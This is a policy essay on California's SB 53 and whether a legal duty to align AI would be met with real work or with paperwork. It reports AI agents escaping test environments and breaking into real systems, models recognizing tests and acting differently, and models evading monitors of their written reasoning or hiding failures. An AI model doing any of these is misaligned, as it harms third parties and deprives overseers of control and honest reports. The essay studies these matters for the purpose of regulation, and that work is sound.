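The first public dispute about compliance with SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which the company had originally adopted voluntarily. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against misaligned behavior and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

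OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, whether it had a legal duty depended on its own assessment of an ability that nobody could measure well.

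In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The document covers the code's four risks and sets out three tiers of increasing danger for all except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI considers its approach exploratory.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend partly on whether people can still monitor the model. A first-tier model can recognize a test if prompted, and deceives people only in narrow situations that someone has set up. A second-tier model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI warns that most of these tiers may change substantially.

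In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

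OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. No authority had publicly ruled on the accusation by early December 2026. In February, the attorney general's office had declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating the earlier accusation.

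OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is weaker than a promise to publish a tier for every model. But the framework also says that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for GPT-6 Astra under the new framework, it should have published a summary. If it did not do the assessment, it would have to explain why its framework allowed that.

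OpenAI did examine the subject despite the missing tiers. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company tested the model in realistic computer environments and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Outsiders may learn more about the model from those tests than they would from a tier. But a legally binding framework is of little use if the company makes its decisions under another one, because neither the attorney general nor an auditor can easily hold the company to the document it uses.

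### Similar behavior at other companies

Anthropic also has two documents, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It had long had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked specific capabilities to specific safeguards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the legally binding document lacks the detailed commitments of the voluntary one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

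Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he was describing a strong incentive for a company to find its own models safe when it tests them.

SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company for breaking the commitments in its safety framework, so a cautious lawyer will want those commitments to be few and flexible, as lawyers did after the SolarWinds case. The law may therefore make companies' promises more reliable but less ambitious.

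Elon Musk's company xAI made a more specific promise in August 2025, before SB 53 applied. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit did not apply to coding models. Another of its models later scored 49 percent, just under the limit. Pollution readings in Gujarat also clustered just under their limit when the plants paid the auditors, though a single score like xAI's could easily be chance.

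The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that in 2026 the Midas Project argued that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, may have broken California law by not publishing required transparency information for a new model. Anyone can check whether that information has been published, so the attorney general could settle such an allegation more easily than one about loss of control.

Most of these accusations come from the Midas Project, for which Gallagher writes. It campaigns for stricter rules and looks for violations, so its list does not show how often companies keep their promises. But its work shows a benefit of SB 53's approach, since an outside group could not have compared the companies' conduct with secret frameworks.

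### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident and others like it (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He brought the suit under two general laws instead of relying on SB 53 alone. One is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

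In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta contrasts what OpenAI told the public with what he alleges it did:

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the attorney general alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | It missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
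| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It used a flawed environment for models it knew to be dangerous |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed or left out safeguards during experiments and did not follow its own internal policies |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all of the incidents. If that is right, the state learned the number through its investigation rather than through SB 53's reporting system.

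The alleged misconduct is largely policy–practice decoupling, a failure to follow stated policies, as in the SolarWinds case, so a court could judge it without measuring alignment. The nuisance claim also concerns the danger to the public, not only what OpenAI said about it, so a company could not avoid that claim just by making fewer promises.

Bonta could bring this case because the agents left traces on other organizations' computers. He would have had much less evidence if they had behaved badly only inside OpenAI.

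### Releases that OpenAI delayed or cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

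This is the best evidence so far that an AI company's safety procedures can change what it does. Writing a framework costs little, but OpenAI had already paid to train this model, and its competitors were releasing theirs. A company with purely ceremonial tests would not normally let them stop a product. The tests could evidently detect at least some misalignment, although a model that passes them might still be misaligned.

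OpenAI had also acted on an earlier test result, under the older Preparedness Framework that it wrote for its own use. According to Park, in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, internal evaluations showed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's highest cybersecurity level, and OpenAI slowed its research and tightened security before releasing the model.

Neither decision shows that SB 53 worked. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the July incident, and it might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra to avoid another incident, to protect its reputation, or because its staff thought it was right. SB 53 could have added to these reasons, since a company that publishes a standard and then ignores a failed test risks a lawsuit. Outsiders also cannot tell how many borderline models passed. To separate the law's effect from the other reasons, a researcher would need to know how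 similar test results affected releases before 2026, or at companies the law does not cover.

The two kinds of evidence about OpenAI are compatible, because a company can treat the framework the law requires as paperwork and still take safety seriously under a separate policy. The danger is that the public then depends on a policy the company can abandon.

### California turns to outside verification

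In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for independent checks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must take steps to select and regulate these organizations, and must convene working groups to help identify standards, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

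Under an earlier version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone and its developer was sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. The enacted version leaves out this presumption, which would have required courts to defer to certificates before anyone knew whether a certificate meant that a model was safe. Courts took decades to give employers a comparable benefit for their grievance procedures.

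The new laws mostly create a supply of auditors without requiring AI companies to hire one. Illinois does require audits, and MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its law as well as California's two. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. BSA, a software industry association, objected that California was setting up an auditing system before the standards for it existed. A trade association has reasons to want less regulation, but the objection is a good one, because verification is only as informative as the standard the auditor applies.

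Gallagher similarly argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow. Such an audit would still catch a company that lied about its procedures.

Newsom released broader recommendations on November 18, three days after Bonta's office announced its suit (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

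Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed that the government decide what results it wants and license competing private organizations to develop ways of achieving them. Gallagher compares this to financial reporting, where a separate board writes the accounting rules under SEC oversight, so no company writes the rules for its own audit.

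State standards would remove the advantage a company now gains by promising little. They would also make companies easier to compare, since OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer define their tiers differently. But the state would have to decide what an auditor should test for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control. The framework proposed that a federal center develop these methods later, together with the companies the center would be measuring.

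## Would a duty to align AI be met with substance or with documents?

Suppose a legislature passes a statute whose main sentence is "A developer shall ensure that its models are aligned." The statute defines an aligned model as one that reliably pursues what its developer or users intend, including when nobody is testing it. SB 53 lets companies describe their own approach to safety, but this statute requires a result. A year later, a regulator asks an AI company to show that it has complied.

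### What the company could show

As of December 2026, the company could offer test scores, a risk report, the name of a safety officer and a review by outsiders.

The test scores come from staged situations. For example, a tester might give a model a task it cannot finish honestly and count how often it pretends to have finished. A bad score is good evidence of misalignment, but a model that recognizes the test may behave well only for that reason, so a good score is weaker evidence of alignment.

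Suppose the regulator starts out 50 percent confident that a model is aligned, and the test catches 60 percent of misaligned models while wrongly flagging 2 percent of aligned ones. If the model passes, her confidence should rise to about 71 percent. Now suppose misaligned models recognize the test nine times out of ten and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches only 6 percent of them, and a pass raises her confidence to just 51 percent.

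Developers have seen models recognize tests since at least 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI models, presents Anthropic's study of the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model might have recognized them. In its full review (2026), METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

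The risk report would be the longest item. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. Anthropic argues that its models are probably not hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that it has not noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

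In this report, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe is unlikely, not that its models are aligned, and it discusses "known misalignment". Under a literal reading of the hypothetical statute, the company would be admitting a violation. A lawyer would want to remove that discussion, although it may be the most useful part of the report.

The regulator would learn least from the safety officer's name. The diversity officers in Kalev and colleagues' study had a yearly figure to track, but a safety officer has no equivalent figure for alignment, and her title does not show whether she can stop a release.

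For the outside review, the company could submit something like the one METR published in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

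A bank might similarly report a low risk of embezzlement because its new clerk cannot open the vault. His lack of access is a good reason not to worry yet, but it isn't evidence that he is honest, and it ends when the bank promotes him. METR's review would help the company under a statute about dangerous models, but under one about aligned models it would be evidence that the company could not show compliance.

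The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The public version of the report left out examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who relied on the public version would therefore have been too optimistic.

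### Proving misalignment is easier than proving alignment

The most direct evidence of misalignment comes from what models have done. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

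In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests by another organization. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases are harder to interpret because a model that believes it is attacking a simulated company may not intend to harm a real one.

Anthropic changed its account of the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its incidents, including the one at AISI, to poor operational security and to two alignment problems, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take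 harmful actions to complete a narrow task. So even when a company has a full record of what a model did, people can disagree about whether the model was misaligned.

When a model has done nothing visibly wrong, developers can look inside it with interpretability methods. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic that these methods can demonstrate misalignment, but he says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

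Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods can give plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. A regulator could demand the same tests before accepting an explanation as evidence.

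Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about six to 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

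Alignment may also become harder to measure. Developers now learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

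A regulator in late 2026 could therefore sometimes prove that a model was misaligned, but no company could prove that its model was aligned.

### How alignment compares with older legal duties

Seven conditions seem to affect whether organizations respond to a law with substance or with documents. The table compares alignment with three older fields on each condition, and question marks show which entries for alignment are uncertain.

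| Condition | Financial controls | Privacy | Cybersecurity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid test | Partial; restatements later expose some failures | Good for websites, poor for internal use of data | Partial; scans and staged attacks | Can reveal misalignment but not rule it out |
| Speed of feedback | Often years | Immediate for websites, otherwise slow or never | Months or years, sometimes never | Days to months for visible misconduct, unknown for hidden misalignment (?) |
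| Vagueness, and who resolves it | Moderate; official standard setters | High; companies first, regulators and courts later | High for general duties, low for lists of controls; companies or official bodies | High; mostly the companies (?) |
| Conflict with core business | Moderate; managers gain from flattering profits | High where tracking earns money | Mostly a matter of cost | Low for obeying customers, high for delaying releases (?) |
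| Independence of checkers | Company pays the auditor, but a public body inspects audits | Low for formal assessments, high for researchers who test websites | Low where companies assess themselves | Low to moderate (?) |
| Authority of staff | Top executives must sign | Privacy officers advise but cannot veto | Varies | Companies have held back models, but by choice (?) |
| Outsiders able to contest | Many, with money at stake | Many for websites, few otherwise | Few, apart from insiders | Some after visible incidents, hardly any otherwise |

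The entry on feedback is uncertain because nobody knows how long a model could hide misalignment. Even visible misconduct can take months to find. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it found three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, but the search missed some records. It found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, when it looked again because it had to assemble records to share with METR, an outside organization.

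The statute is vague because it does not specify whose intentions count when a developer and a user disagree, or how often a model may fail and still be "reliably" aligned. Companies now mostly answer such questions themselves. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows Anthropic setting its own safety goals, revising them and marking them complete. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October.

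That goal is harder to manipulate than many company standards because the outsiders' findings provide a benchmark. But it concerns misuse, where an attempt to get past a safeguard usually either works or fails. A company would find it harder to write such a goal for hidden misalignment. The table's entry on vagueness is uncertain because governments may take over setting standards, as California's governor has recommended.

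Competition creates the clearest conflict between alignment and the business. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown at the time. A company whose models improve this quickly has little time to develop a good test before it has a more capable model to test.

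The best-known outside checkers have close ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR employees could not meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

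METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the risk was low but said the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

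METR's access has also improved. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors and no longer had a veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). But Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and in November METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on that evidence.

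The entry on staff is uncertain because no law guarantees the influence that safety staff have. OpenAI shelved a model after alignment tests, but outsiders do not know who could have overruled that decision. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei's list of safety measures that cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and a delay in releasing a model. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Amodei also argues that dropping the company's commitment to pause gave it necessary flexibility.

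People outside the company can dispute its account of an incident if the incident left traces on their computers. But they can hardly dispute a claim that a model has no hidden goals, because they lack both the model's internal records and a test that would settle the question.

Some of these conditions favor documents, especially the lack of a valid test and the companies' control over the standards. The very small number of companies building the most advanced models, a condition not in the table, favors substance because a regulator could know each company well. METR covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). New York City's regulator, by contrast, has to work out which of thousands of employers use hiring software. Journalists and former employees can also follow what each company does more easily when there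 are few of them. But a regulator with only a few companies to learn from may adopt their ideas about what can reasonably be done.

### The parts of alignment that customers pay for

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to make models that follow instructions. A programmer will stop paying for a coding assistant that deletes her files or ignores her requests. The company loses money from such failures whether or not a statute forbids them, and it can count complaints and cancelled subscriptions. Much of the work called alignment would therefore continue without a legal duty.

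Customers do not reward alignment they cannot observe. If one coding assistant admits that it could not fix a bug, and another hides the bug so well that nobody finds it for a year, the second may get better reviews, even though customers would prefer honesty if they could recognize it. A company that trains its models on customers' ratings may therefore teach them to hide failures.

Some failures do not involve customers. A company may use a model for its own research months before anyone else can buy it, and if that model quietly did poor work on safety research, no customer would complain. A company may also profit from a training method that makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz comments on lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, grading during training put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which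 can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable regardless of what it is going to do. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources worked without restrictions or monitoring.

Under the hypothetical statute, a company could spend heavily on making its models follow customers' instructions and truthfully report that they had become more aligned by every measure it used, without spending more on reducing hidden misalignment. This work would look like substantive compliance, and part of it would be, but the company would have done that part anyway. The regulator would learn more by asking what the company does for alignment that its customers would never notice.

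Meeting the duty in substance would include checking models before internal use, keeping their reasoning readable even when this reduces performance somewhat, and searching for problems that nobody has reported. A company may do these things because its staff care or because it fears a disaster. That fear is reasonable after the incidents of 2026, and it gives companies a business reason to look for hidden problems too. But a disaster is unlikely, even though the loss would be very large, while a delay costs them money every day.

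### When documents cost almost nothing

AI can now write most of the documents companies would produce under the statute. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators cheaply and with little human help. This automated compliance would help small companies most, because large ones can more easily afford compliance staff.

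They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only when AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. A legislature could then pass a law early without burdening companies before cheap tools exist. They also suggest that using these tools properly could count as evidence of compliance.

A trigger that delays a law until compliance is cheap enough suits a duty that companies know how to meet but find expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as preparing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product. For an alignment duty, AI could cut the administrative costs to almost nothing while nobody knew what substantive work would be enough. If the trigger measured only administrative costs, the law would take effect once companies could describe their alignment work cheaply, whether or not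 they could do it well. Treating the use of a tool as evidence of compliance would also invite deference to the tool, unless someone had shown that it detects misalignment.

Documents reveal less about the company that submits them when they take little work to produce. Suppose a careful company, which has already run its tests, needs 200 hours to write them up, while a careless one needs 2,000 hours to invent a consistent set of results. Most careless companies will not bother, so a report is evidence of care. If AI reduces either task to an hour, both kinds of company will submit a report. The regulator should then give little weight to a report's length or polish and ask for things that a careless company cannot invent, such as records that someone else also holds.

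Using AI to write compliance documents frees engineers from forms that only an auditor would read. But engineers who used to discover hazards by writing an analysis themselves learn less when AI writes it. A company might therefore automate its reports to the regulator but still make engineers write their own account of how a model could fail.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes a more ambitious system with two programs. The Inspector checks whether an AI system complies with the law. If it does not, the Mechanic changes the system's code, data or documentation, and the Inspector checks again, until it finds no violation. Marino and Lane consider passing a noncompliant system an especially serious error, and they want it to be rare.

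Repeated testing makes those errors more likely. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes a misaligned model 5 percent of the time, and the Mechanic keeps making changes that do not fix the problem. If each check is independent, the model has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. In practice, the Mechanic might do more damage by learning which changes satisfy the Inspector. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a separate test that the Mechanic never sees and by asking how many attempts the company made.

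The Inspector also needs accurate information, because a company could run a perfect Inspector on false records. Marino and Lane point out that some of the information may come from sources that shouldn't be trusted without verification, and that verifying it without direct access is still an open problem.

Checking may also come to require less human labor, as it did in Anthropic's search for incidents. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed more closely. At five minutes each, a person would have needed nearly 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

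The search found the known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, but all four involved unauthorized access to real systems, which leaves clear traces. It might still have missed a model that subtly misled a researcher. Claude was also checking the work of other Claude models, which might share its blind spots. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. An outside model would provide a better second check, and a regulator could test either model by adding records of known misconduct to the ones it reviews.

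Automation will probably help regulators most where they can check a company's claims against detailed records of what it did. It helps least with claims about what a model would do in an untested situation, because reading more records does not supply the missing evidence.

### What different laws would leave open

A legislature that wanted aligned models could pass the one-sentence statute, but it could also make companies disclose evidence, assign evaluators to them, or make them pay for harm. Each of these approaches could fail in a different way.

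An outcome duty covers every method a company might use, including methods nobody has thought of yet, and makes the people who know most about the model responsible. But if the regulator enforced it literally, every large developer would probably be in violation, because models still misbehave sometimes. The regulator would have to choose which violations to punish, and would naturally ask which companies had tried hard enough. The duty to ensure alignment would then become a duty to take reasonable care, which companies could show with the same reports, officers and reviews as before.

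The legislature could prevent this by banning the release of any model until its developer had proved it aligned. Since nobody can do that yet, the law would in effect ban new models, or the regulator would have to accept weaker proof. A ban might be justified if the danger were great enough, but legislators should choose it openly rather than enact it by requiring a property they cannot measure. A literal duty would also penalize the companies most candid about misalignment, because a company that looked for it less carefully would have nothing to admit.

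**A duty to disclose evidence** would require a company to hand over its test results, including the failures, along with records of incidents and the reasoning behind its decisions. Nobody would have to decide whether a model is aligned. Regulators could compare companies and learn which tests predict later trouble. The main weakness is that a company might avoid gathering evidence it would have to disclose. The law could reduce that problem by requiring every company to run certain tests, though companies would then train their models with those tests in mind.

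Public disclosure also conflicts with secrecy. If companies redact the most informative evidence, readers will see conclusions they cannot check. A regulator could receive the full version in confidence, but it would need staff who understand it. The law might also have to protect the evidence itself. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities should not reduce the ability to scrutinize AI. A rule against training methods that make models harder to monitor would be narrower than a duty to align them, and inspectors could check compliance partly from training records.

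**Assigned evaluators** would address Gyges's complaint about independence. A public body would assign and pay the evaluators, much as in the Gujarat reform, and guarantee their access. This would be affordable because there are few companies. Evaluators working inside a company could also notice things missing from reports, such as a safety test that managers keep postponing.

But evaluators chosen by the government would have no better test for hidden misalignment than METR has, and they might settle for a checklist. The regulator could test the evaluators with planted faults and publish how many they found, which would help the public judge how much to trust a clean evaluation. It would also be hard to find independent evaluators at first, because most people with the necessary skills have worked for the companies or know people who do.

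Liability for harm lets a court wait until harm has occurred, so nobody has to measure alignment in advance. The company decides how to prevent damage and pays for any it causes. If its managers cannot measure alignment either, they may respond by limiting what the model can access or by releasing it later, which would still make people safer.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $300 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to lose only $3 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society. Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap, but an insurer would also need some way to judge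 which models were risky.

Victims would also have to trace the harm to the model, and a near miss would cost the company nothing. In a negligence lawsuit, the company could again defend itself with evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, would remove that defense. The company could then gain from its safety documents only if they helped it prevent harm.
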